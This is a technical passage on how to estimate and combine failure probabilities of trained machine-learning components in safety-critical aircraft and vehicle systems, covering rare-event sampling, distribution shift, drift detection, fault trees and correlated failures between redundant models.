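In a simulator, testers can create bad conditions more often than they occur in real use and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Each simulated case gets a weight equal to its probability in real use divided by its probability in the simulation. The sum of the failed cases' weights, divided by the total number of simulated cases, estimates the real failure probability.

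The sign alert might fail mainly when a low sun, a wet taxiway and a faded sign coincide. If each occurs independently on 1% of approaches, all three occur together once in a million. The tester simulates each condition independently in half the runs, so all three coincide in one run out of eight. Each of those runs gets a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶. If the alert fails in half of them, it fails in one sixteenth of all runs, and the estimated failure probability is 8 × 10⁻⁶/16 = 5 × 10⁻⁷. A thousand runs would produce about 62 failures, with a standard error of around 12% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need some 125 million approaches to produce as many failures.

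This method needs far fewer runs, but it depends on knowing what makes the alert fail. Suppose the alert also fails, for some unknown reason, on one in 100,000 ordinary approaches, meaning those with none of the three conditions. Only 125 of the thousand simulated runs are ordinary approaches, so the chance of seeing even one of these failures is about 0.1%. The tester would report a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ with a small standard error, when the true value is about 10⁻⁵, or 20 times higher.

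The estimate also depends on the accuracy of the weights. If each of the three conditions is twice as common as assumed, the estimate is too low by a factor of eight. Faded signs and wet taxiways may well be unrelated, but a low sun and a wet taxiway might occur together more or less often than they would by chance. The simulated images must also affect the network the same way real ones do, including in the rare conditions, where the tester has the fewest real images for comparison.

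A related method, splitting, estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. In a driving simulation, the tester might first find the 10% of runs in which a car comes closest to a collision, start many new runs from those moments, keep the closest 10% of these, and repeat. Nine such stages can estimate a probability of 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹ with a manageable number of runs at each. This works when collisions develop gradually and the tester can measure how close each run is to one. If a network suddenly stops recognising a pedestrian, the earlier stages may show no sign of the failure.

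### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme-value theory lets a tester use real near misses instead of simulated failures. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of floods that happen less than once a century from a few decades of river levels. The tester chooses a high threshold and looks at the amounts y by which measurements exceed it. Under fairly general mathematical conditions, if the threshold is high enough, the chance that an exceedance is larger than y is approximately

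(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ means that very large values are more common, and a negative one that there is a maximum.

For a car, the measurement could be how hard it has to brake to avoid an obstacle. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 encounters required braking above a threshold of 4 metres per second squared, and that σ is 0.4. The tyres allow at most 8.8, so a collision means exceeding the threshold by 4.8, or 12 times σ. The table shows how the estimated probability of a collision depends on ξ.

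| ξ | Estimated collisions per encounter |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

With only 100 exceedances, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could not clearly rule out any of these rows. The same near misses are compatible with a collision rate of one in 45,000 encounters and with collisions never happening.

More data would narrow the range, but the method also assumes that collisions are extreme versions of the near misses. That is plausible for a car that sometimes reacts a little late, but wrong for one that occasionally fails to see a pedestrian, because such a failure may not resemble any of the late reactions. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same objection to treating software like a bridge. Engineers can overload a bridge and infer how it will behave under normal loads, but software tends to fail on particular combinations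 of events, not because some measurable stress gets too high.

Günther and Liggesmeyer extrapolate in a similar way by assuming that a classifier's scores follow a normal distribution. In simulations where this assumption held, their estimated upper limit on the error rate was wrong in only about six cases per million. For a classifier with a measured error rate of 6%, the limit was 12.3% with 150 test points and 7.9% with 300. The calculation is reliable if the assumption holds, but a few hundred scores can reveal only a large departure from the normal distribution.

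### Reused tests, wrong labels and new versions

All these calculations assume that the test data are new to the developer, but developers often test many versions of a model on the same data. Suppose that they test 100 versions on 3,000 examples, hoping to support a failure probability of 10⁻³, and that every version has a slightly higher failure probability. Each has about a 5% chance of passing without a failure. If the versions make unrelated errors, there is a 99% chance that at least one passes.

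When developers learn only whether each version passed, they can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% among the 100 versions. The number of examples needed rises only from 3/p to ln(100/0.05)/p = 7.6/p. But if they look at the images a version got wrong and train the next one on them, the correction is not enough and they need a new set of images for the final test.

Wrong labels can make a model look worse or better than it is. Testers can check apparent failures by hand, but failures that the labels hide are harder to find, because testers rarely recheck tests that the model seems to have passed. If the labels reveal only a fraction d of the true failures, n tests without an apparent failure support a failure probability of 3/(dn), not 3/n. If d is one half, the developer needs twice as many tests to support the same probability.

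Test results from before an update may not apply to the updated model. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to repair a program can introduce a new fault, and that the harm this might do has no upper limit. They see no way to gain confidence in the repaired version except to run it for a long time without a failure. Retraining a neural network can change all of its parameters at once, so retraining it to fix its behaviour in fog may also change its behaviour in sunshine. Driverless cars also get regular software updates, so Waymo's miles were driven by a succession of versions. Treating those miles as one long test assumes that no update made the cars more dangerous.

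A developer can save part of the old evidence by comparing the two versions directly. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two give different answers, so

P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(the answers differ)

The developer can estimate the last term without labels by running both versions on the same images and looking for differences. If three million new images produced no difference, that term would be at most 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. A worthwhile update will change some answers, but people then need to label only the images on which the versions disagree.

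## Does the estimate hold when operating conditions differ from the test data?

Test results can go out of date even if nobody updates the model, because its failure probability depends on which inputs arrive. Suppose a network misses a sign in one image out of 10,000 by day and one out of 100 at night. If 1% of the images in use are night images, its failure probability is

0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 10⁻² ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻⁴

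If the airline adds evening flights and the night share rises to 10%, the same network has a failure probability of

0.90 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.10 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³

This is more than five times higher. When the inputs in use differ from the inputs in testing, machine-learning researchers call the difference a distribution shift.

### What reweighting can correct

The second calculation uses reweighting. The assessor keeps the measured error rate for each condition and multiplies it by the condition's new share. This corrects for only one of the changes in the table.

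| Change | Example | Can reweighting correct the estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Known conditions become more or less frequent | More flights at night | Yes, if the tests included enough night images |
| The correct answer changes | Airports decide that a No Entry sign with a certain plate below it applies only to ground vehicles | No, testers must relabel the images of such signs |
| A condition appears that was missing from the tests | Snow covers the signs at a new airport | No, testers must collect images of it |

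Even in the favourable case, the result can be very uncertain. If 1% of a 10,000-image test set are night images, there are only 100 of them, and the network would miss about one. With one miss in 100, the true miss rate could be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence. At a night share of 10%, night images alone could contribute 0.47% to the failure probability, more than four times the estimate above.

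Reweighting also assumes that the mix of images within each condition is the same in operation as in the tests. Suppose the night error rate of 1% is an average over lit taxiways, where the network errs on 0.5% of images, and unlit taxiways, where it errs on 5.5%. In the tests, one night image in ten came from an unlit taxiway. At an airport where half of the night images come from unlit taxiways, the night error rate is 3%, and the failure probability is 3.1 × 10⁻³ instead of 1.1 × 10⁻³.

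Sometimes the inputs change only because a system records them differently. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Customers' recorded activity can fall because they listen less, or because a database fault replaces their activity with zeros. When customers listened less, reweighting estimated the model's F1 score with an average error of 0.01. With the database fault, the average error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change. Reweighting had treated active customers with missing records as inactive. A smeared camera lens could cause the same mistake in an estimate for the sign detector, if the assessor took the blurred images for fog.

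### Dividing the inputs into cells

Finer conditions reduce the problem of a changing mix. The small cells in Dong and colleagues' reliability assessment model take this to its limit, because each is meant to have a single correct answer. Their main example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a model sorts points in a square into two classes. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights. The method has four steps:

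1. The assessor finds the smallest distance between two data points with different labels and makes the cells slightly smaller. In the example this distance is 0.004013 and the square has sides of length 1, so cells with sides of 0.004 divide it into 250 × 250.
2. The assessor estimates how often each cell occurs in use with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every data point and adds the bumps together.
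3. The assessor draws random points from each cell, runs the model on them, and counts the answers that differ from the cell's correct label. A cell that contains data points with conflicting labels gets an error rate of 100%.
4. The assessor multiplies each cell's error rate by its share of use and adds up the products.

This is the day-and-night calculation with 62,500 conditions instead of two. If the profile changes, the assessor can keep the results of step 3 and repeat only steps 2 and 4.

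Dong and colleagues have to adapt the method for images because, even if each of the 196,608 colour values in one of their images could take only two levels, there would be about 10⁵⁹⁰⁰⁰ cells. They use a second network to compress each image to between 8 and 16 numbers, and estimate from these how often similar images occur. Each cell then consists of all the images in which every pixel is within a fixed amount of the corresponding pixel in a known image. They test a random sample of these cells.

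The table compares their estimates with the ordinary error rate on test data. Adversarial training means training a network on images altered to fool it, so that it learns to resist small alterations.

| Data | Training | Test error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | Ordinary | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Ordinary | 2.4% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Adversarial | 2.1% | 0.018% |
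| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary | 8.5% | 32% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

These gaps are a reason for caution. The method assumes that the data represent real use, and if they do, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. Yet the new estimate is 50 times lower than the test error for ordinary training on digits and almost four times higher for ordinary training on photographs. The many empty cells probably explain part of the gap for the square, because the method counts the model's most frequent answer in an empty cell as correct. For the digits, the researchers sampled 70,000 cells from a dataset of 70,000 images, 60,000 of which were training images, so most of the cells probably lay around images the network had been trained on.

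The method also treats all images within a cell as equally likely. Its estimates for photographs therefore depend heavily on how the network performs under random pixel noise, which may have little to do with the glare, blur and dirt that affect real camera images. This could also explain why adversarial training cuts the estimated failure probability by more than two thirds while nearly doubling the test error.

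The stated confidence limits do not account for these problems. For the square, the limit at 97.5% confidence is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The formula gives this limit only if the number the researchers list as a variance is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit is 0.88%, which is still only half the test error.

Dong and colleagues also tried the method on three applications. For a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and wind farms, they used a fault tree to trace how misclassification leads to the vehicle coming too close to the equipment. Adversarial training improved the detector's estimated reliability. For a wheeled robot that reads five kinds of traffic sign, adversarial training reduced average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and they warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness. For a decision tree that predicts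 how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients, the method's result agreed with an estimate from 100,000 plain random samples. This supports the sampling technique but does not show that the result predicts errors on future patients.

They admit that the main difficulties with real images remain unsolved: learning from sparse data how often inputs occur, finding the correct label for cells without data, and knowing which variations occur within a cell. They expect these problems to be easier for driverless cars, which have collected far more data.

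In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Xingyu Zhao (2026), one of the method's developers, has since proposed that assessors estimate how often each variation of an input occurs in practice, instead of assuming that all variations are equally likely. Assessors would also check whether the resulting reliability estimates predict failures in later use. This research programme does not yet have a validated method.

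Later work has also moved from tiny cells to coarse categories, whose frequencies are easier to measure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses groups of tasks as its categories. In its evaluation, the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions are 90% of the first kind would get correct answers 87% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix 59%. Zhao notes that the mixes in the evaluation were illustrative rather than measured.

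If an assessor cannot justify a single mix of operating conditions, Zhao suggests using a range. An assessor who knows only that the night share is between 1% and 10% can put the failure probability between 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.1 × 10⁻³, and use the higher value in the fault tree.

### Staying inside the operational design domain

A manufacturer that cannot predict the night share can forbid night operation. The failure probability is then 10⁻⁴ whatever the airline's schedule, as long as the day images still resemble those in the tests. An ODD sets such limits, removing some conditions from the sum and listing those that testers have to cover. It can also keep the system out of untested conditions, provided someone notices when the aircraft is about to enter them.

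If a car's operational design domain (ODD) permits night operation, the car can operate at night 1% or 10% of the time and remain within it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) therefore describes operating conditions as a probability distribution over driving scenarios instead of a set of permitted scenarios. In its example, the same car drives on the same city roads in winter and summer, but 14% of scenarios are adverse in winter and 9% in summer.

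An ODD guarantees a ceiling on the average error rate, because an average can never exceed the highest rate among the permitted conditions. The developer could therefore keep the sign alert within its limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for every possible mix of conditions by showing that it meets the limit in each one. This would take 15,000 approaches without a missed alert in each condition, or 150,000 for ten conditions. These tests would still not protect against a change of mix within a condition, such as more unlit taxiways at night.

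### Are the data representative?

All these calculations require data that represent real use, and assessors have few tools for checking this. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis examined the available methods in *MLEAP* (2024), a two-year research project for EASA on approving machine learning in aviation. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative, and tested methods on a collision-avoidance system for drones, images of damaged aircraft, and recordings of air traffic controllers.

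None of the methods isolated even a few of these factors. Most were designed for other purposes, such as measuring how similar two samples are, so experts still had to interpret the results. The tests on speech data produced nothing useful. The consortium explains that measuring representativeness objectively would require knowing the true extent and distribution of what the data describe. This requirement is circular, because assessors collect data when they don't know that distribution.

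The consortium also describes a trade-off between representing real use and covering rare cases, because developers have to include more rare cases than occur in reality for the model to learn them. It recommends using the ODD to decide what balance is acceptable.

Reweighting can largely remove this trade-off for a test set. Suppose the developer knows that 10% of the images in use will be taken at night. A representative set of 10,000 images has 1,000 night images, and the standard error of the estimated failure probability is about 30% of the estimate. If the developer collects 5,000 day images and 5,000 night images, and weights the two error rates by 0.9 and 0.1, the standard error falls to about 17%. The second set gives a better estimate only because the developer knows the night share in use and can weight the results to match it.

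### Constant failure rates and changing conditions

In a fault tree, engineers usually treat the failure rate of a camera or computer as constant. This is a reasonable approximation because manufacturers screen out early defects and operators replace parts before they wear out. A trained network does not wear out, but a constant rate can be a poor approximation for it because its failure probability can change a hundredfold between day and night. Replacing the computer it runs on does not affect this change.

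Changes that repeat every day or every year are not a problem for an average over the aircraft's life, but lasting changes, such as a new type of lighting at many airports, make the average wrong. An operator therefore has to keep checking the estimate after the system enters service.

The most direct check is to label some recorded images and count the misses. In 5,000 images, the network from the first example should miss about one sign if 1% of the images are taken at night, and five or six if 10% are. If the images are independent, an alarm at four misses would detect this change 79% of the time, with a 2% chance of a false alarm. But counting failures does not work when they are very rare. If the rate of a catastrophic failure rose tenfold from 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have only 0.6 such failures on average in its whole life.

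Many operators monitor the inputs instead, which needs no labels. A shift detector compares recent inputs with a reference set and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five common detectors on census data for simulated periods of 30 days. The population stability index, which compares histograms, raised a false alarm every day with 50 records a day, and on 1.6 days out of 30 with 200 records a day. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, hardly ever raised a false alarm but missed nearly all the real changes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did best, raising few false alarms and detecting up to 90% of the larger changes.

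*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that detection generally improves with the number of images in each comparison, though a detector's performance can vary with the model and the shift. Waiting for more images also delays the alarm. An aircraft that approaches two No Entry signs per flight needs 100 flights to collect 200 approaches.

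An operator may not need a statistical detector for a known condition such as night. The operator can use a clock to identify which images were taken at night. If their share rose from 1% to 10%, the expected number in a batch of 50 would rise from 0.5 to 5.

### Does a detected shift mean a less accurate model?

An assessor also needs to know whether a shift changes the failure probability, and the size of the shift predicts this poorly. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) measured how the accuracy of a model for tabular data changed under several shifts. Accuracy fell by 83.5 percentage points on the Covertype dataset, by 8.9 on Camelyon17, and by 1.5 on Amazon, where the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. On census data, where the reference data covered men and the new data covered women, accuracy rose by 9.5 points.

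*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) compares how a model classifies tumours in tissue images from two outside sites. Images from both sites differed greatly from those at the original site, but the model's accuracy fell substantially at only one.

On average, larger shifts from the test data tend to bring larger losses in performance. *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (2026) examines this in detectors of radio interference and similar faults, using a rank correlation that is 1 if a more severe shift always brings a larger loss and 0 if there is no such tendency. The average over 52 comparisons was 0.50, and ten showed no positive relationship. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) cites a correlation above 0.60 between shift size and error across time-series datasets, but also several studies in which shift measures predicted accuracy poorly.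 A correlation of this size can help an operator decide which systems to inspect first, but it does not give an assessor a new failure probability.

Monitors that check only inputs also cannot detect a change in the correct answer if the inputs stay the same, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out. For example, if airports changed the meaning of a sign but not its appearance, the images would not change. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) demonstrates this by changing the relationship between inputs and answers in simulated data. The classifier became substantially less precise, but three types of input monitor gave no reliable alarm.

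Some researchers therefore try to detect harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the model's expected loss too far above its normal level. This is closer to what an assessor needs, although the loss still has to measure the right kind of failure. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor designed not to raise an alarm when a shift is harmless. It had few false alarms in tests, but its guarantee depends on assumptions about how the data change, which an operator cannot fully check without labels.

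### What evidence survives a change

With Dong and colleagues' method, an assessor can keep the error rate in each condition when the airline changes its schedule, and update only the shares. Retraining the network makes the error rates out of date but leaves the shares valid, because the weather does not depend on the network. The developer can measure the new error rates quickly with the labelled test images, provided those images played no part in developing the new version. A record of operation is harder to replace. The developer can run the retrained network on recorded images, but a car or aircraft that had reacted differently would have recorded different images afterwards.

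Safety standards allow a manufacturer to use such records to argue that a component is "proven in use", but Morikawa and Matsubara report that the software must be identical down to the last bit and, under IEC 61508, have a history of at least a year. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) likewise describes the standard's statistical approach as valid only if the software has not changed at all. A developer who retrains a model every few months could never build up the required history.

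Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor count part of the evidence gathered before conditions changed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends it to pairs of failure rates, one before a change and one after, so that an assessor can state how confident they are that the change did not raise the failure rate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply this to their car, which has driven in winter without a failure and will now be driven in summer. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, partly because it has fewer adverse scenarios. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones.

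The benefit levels off with more winter driving, because more winter data cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse. The 90% confidence that summer is no worse is also a judgement. Summer has less rain and darkness, but it could have more cyclists, and the car might handle rain better than cyclists. For a retrained model, the assessor would need a comparable reason to believe that the new version is no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work.

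Detailed records make evidence easier to reuse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes logs that store the software version and driving conditions with each decision. An assessor can then select, for example, all decisions by version 5.2 at junctions with traffic lights on dry days. The paper also shows that if a log records failures without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms, even an assessor who tries to interpret it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

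The safety case needs similar labels. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) tag each part of the argument and turn each piece of evidence into a measurement or a logical formula. After a change, a search through the tags identifies the evidence that is no longer valid. They illustrate this with the emergency brake of a driverless factory vehicle. The search finds only tagged dependencies, so if nobody recorded that the test images came from a brightly lit factory, it would not flag them when the vehicle moved to a darker one.

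## Can fault trees, failure mode analysis and redundancy calculations include a trained model?

Once an assessor has a failure probability for a trained model, they need to combine it with the failure probabilities of the rest of the system. Some of the tools for this can include a model with little change, but any calculation that multiplies two failure probabilities needs much more care.

### False negatives and false positives as failure modes

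Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. The assessor lists the ways each component can fail and works out the effects of each failure, first locally and then on the whole system. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), a guide for European space projects, recommends an FMEA as the minimum for machine-learning components. Engineers can do one without knowing how the model will work internally, because the analysis is about interfaces and how failures spread.

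ECSS gives the example of a lunar lander in which a model's estimate of the distance to the ground determines when the engines fire. Firing too late (a false negative) makes the lander crash, while firing too early (a false positive) wastes fuel, which may do little harm if there is enough in reserve.

The European regulator EASA asked for a link between a model's performance metrics and the safety assessment. In response, *AI Safety* (Ranieri and colleagues, 2025) connects the metrics of a binary classifier directly to its failure modes, so that an assessor can set safety requirements on the metrics. The table applies this idea to the sign detector, which missed 60 of 2,000 signs and reported a sign in 85 of the 8,000 images without one.

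| Failure mode | Matching metric | Test result | Effect if it persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative | 1 − recall | 60/2,000 = 3.0% | The crew gets no alert |
| False positive | False positive rate | 85/8,000 = 1.1% | The crew stops for nothing and may start to ignore alerts |

Precision would be a poor choice for the second row because it depends on how common signs are. The detector's precision was 96% in the test, where a fifth of the images showed a sign. If only 2% of the images in use show one, its precision drops to 65%, because there are many more chances for a false alarm per real sign.

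A model that distinguishes several kinds of sign can also misclassify one as another. With 43 kinds, there are 43 × 42 = 1,806 possible confusions, which the assessor has to group by their effects. Reading a 30 km/h limit as 80 is dangerous, while reading 80 as 30 mostly delays the journey.

The column for causes is harder to fill in. For a valve, an engineer might enter corrosion and choose an inspection interval to suit. For the sign detector, fog and dirt are reasonable entries, but nobody can show that the list is complete. Simple self-checks also don't help much in detecting a missed sign. A computer can detect a dead camera at once because the camera stops sending data, but "no sign" is a valid output that the network gives correctly thousands of times an hour.

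### A basic event that depends on the weather

Counting the signs the model misses over whole approaches gives the probability of its basic event in the fault tree. This probability can be used at an OR gate without difficulty, because the sum of the input probabilities is an upper limit on the output probability whether or not the events are independent. An AND gate is more difficult because a single average probability may not reveal causes that the two events share.

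Suppose a car looks for pedestrians with a camera and, as a backup, a laser scanner, and that both work badly in fog.

| | Fog (1% of encounters) | Clear weather (99%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network misses the pedestrian | 5% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Laser scanner misses the pedestrian | 5% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Both miss | 0.25% | 0.000025% | 0.0025% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 10⁻⁶. The correct figure is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 25 times higher, even though the two sensors fail independently in any given weather. In general,

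P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + Cov(q₁, q₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the averages, and q₁ and q₂ are the failure probabilities in each condition. Cov is their covariance, which is positive if conditions that are bad for one sensor tend to be bad for the other.

The assessor can avoid the mistake by calculating the tree once for fog and once for clear weather, then weighting the two results. This works only for conditions that somebody has thought of and measured. The same condition can also affect a human backup. The pilots are the backup for the sign alert, but fog hides the sign from them too.

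### What a second channel is worth

Often the assessor doesn't know which conditions cause trouble for both channels. A cruder method, the beta-factor model, assumes that a share β of each channel's failures also disables the other:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The table shows the result for two channels that each fail with probability 10⁻³.

| Share of failures in common (β) | P(both fail) |
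|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

If a tenth of the failures are shared, the second channel makes the system ten times safer instead of a thousand times. A third channel would add almost nothing if the shared failures disabled it too.

The redundancy calculation therefore depends on β, and measuring β takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a joint failure would support a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. Supporting 10⁻⁶ would take three million, the same number needed to test the pair as a single system, so redundancy would not reduce the testing required. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence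 at the very low failure probabilities that critical systems require, and they found the other arguments for independence too weak to accept it as an axiom.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers had hoped to get failures that were independent by having separate teams write the same program, a method called N-version programming. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the idea with 27 students at two American universities. Without discussing the work with each other, the students each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

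In a million random tests, six programs never failed and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But some tests made eight programs fail at once. If failures were independent, the chance of seeing even one such test would have been only about one in 5,000, even if every program had failed on 1% of the tests, which is more than any of them did. The students had also given surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it.

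Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

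Ron and colleagues still recommend the method because, for little effort, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. But the improvement is much smaller than an AND-gate calculation would give, since trios of independent programs would have averaged less than one failure in the whole million.

### Models that fail together

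Separately trained models might do better or worse than separately written programs. They aren't written from a specification that could be misread, but they often learn from similar images and have trouble with the same small, distant or half-hidden objects. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran seven object detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and counted the misses and false detections the models shared. The table shows how many errors three of the pairs share, calculated from these results.

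| Pair of detectors | Average error rate | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Share of errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 19.6% | 7.1% | 3.9% | 36% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 18.5% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 52% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 18.8% | 14.5% | 3.6% | 77% |

The two YOLO models, which have similar designs, share three quarters of their errors. Even the most different pair shares over a third, so assuming a β of 10% would be much too optimistic. These shares come from errors on single images of one simulated town, and they might differ for the rarer failures that last through a whole approach.

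Adding more models helped less and less. The share of objects that every model got wrong fell from 19.4% with one model to 9.6% with two and 4.4% with five. With five cameras feeding copies of one model, it was 9.7%.

These figures are also a best case, because the system has to determine which model is right. If it accepts every detection by any model, it misses only what all the models miss, but it repeats every model's false alarms. If it requires all the models to agree, the reverse applies. Requiring five models to agree gave a mean average precision of 0.41, compared with 0.52 for a single model.

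Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Such errors are especially bad for redundancy, because comparing the two answers does not reveal them. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across different companies and architectures. Better training may therefore lower p while raising β. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, though some of the answers may have leaked into the training data.

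Different models also fail together if they get the same bad input. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes this point about groups of AI agents that consult one faulty source. Similarly, if two accurate networks use the same camera, β is close to 100% for failures caused by a dirty lens.

Designers can vary several things to reduce β. Delseny and colleagues list what each kind of variation protects against:

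- different training data, against corrupted or noisy data
- different types of model, against the weaknesses of one type
- different software frameworks, against faults in a framework
- different sensors, against a model's local weaknesses
- different computers, against hardware failures

They say that estimating how much protection this gives is an open challenge. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) similarly treats the correlation between failures as the main factor in how useful diversity is.

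ECSS recommends that one machine-learning component should not compensate for the failure of another, which is a sensible default but stricter than the evidence requires. In Nagao and Machida's simulation, both models in the best pair were wrong on 7% of objects, while each alone was wrong on about 20%. An assessor can give credit for an improvement of that size if tests of the pair have shown it, but should not calculate it by multiplying the models' individual error rates.

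### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events or quantities with arrows from causes to effects. Each event or quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Multiplying the matching entries gives the probability of any complete scenario. A fault tree is a special case in which the tables for the gates contain only zeros and ones.

In the pedestrian example, one arrow would run from "fog" to "camera misses" and another to "scanner misses". The network then gives the correct 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ without anyone splitting the tree. An analyst can also use it to work backwards from an observed failure. If the camera has missed a pedestrian, the probability of fog rises from 1% to about 50%, and the probability that the scanner misses the same pedestrian rises from 0.1% to 2.5%.

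But this approach requires more probabilities. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows. Few developers have data for all of them, so experts fill in the rest, and the result may look more precise than it is.

A vehicle can also run a Bayesian network while driving and enter what it currently observes. This dynamic assessment estimates the current risk to that vehicle, whereas an ordinary assessment gives an average over the life of a fleet. The vehicle can then use the estimate to decide whether to slow down or hand over to a simpler system.

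### A shift detector in a platoon

Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, apply this to platooning, in which automated vehicles closely follow a leader with a human driver. A neural network reads speed-limit signs, and a shift detector called SafeML checks whether the image resembles the training data. The system works in four steps:

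1. The neural network reads the sign, for instance as a limit of 60 km/h.
2. SafeML compares the image's red, green and blue values with those of the training images for that limit. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become the other.
3. SafeML estimates, by repeated random sampling, how often a distance this large would arise by chance. If the answer is 1% or less for any of the three colours, it flags the reading as unreliable.
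4. A Bayesian network combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensors. It gives a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure", in which the vehicle falls back on adaptive cruise control.

Arshadizadeh and colleagues trained the sign reader on a German dataset with 43 kinds of sign and tested the system in simulation. Without SafeML, misreadings could pass unnoticed. In one case with a limit of 30 km/h and a speed of 80 km/h, "fully safe" was still the most probable state, at 42%, the same as after a correct reading. When SafeML flagged a problem, "critical ML failure" became the most probable state, at 42% to 54%, although speed and distance looked normal in most cases.

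The experiment shows that a system-level calculation can include a model's unreliability and change what the vehicle does as a result, but not how much safer the vehicle becomes. SafeML raised the flag in eight of the ten cases listed in the main comparison, although two of those eight readings were correct. These ten cases were selected, so they cannot provide a detection rate. The researchers acknowledge that SafeML sometimes misses unreliable readings. Because it compares colours, it would probably not flag a misreading of a well-lit sign with ordinary colours.

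The six probabilities are not accident frequencies either. With the flag raised and a supposed limit of 60 km/h, the probability of "fully safe" rises from 2.4% at 40 km/h to 3.0% at 90 km/h. Speeding should not make a vehicle safer, so the network's tables need checking before anyone compares its output with a safety target.

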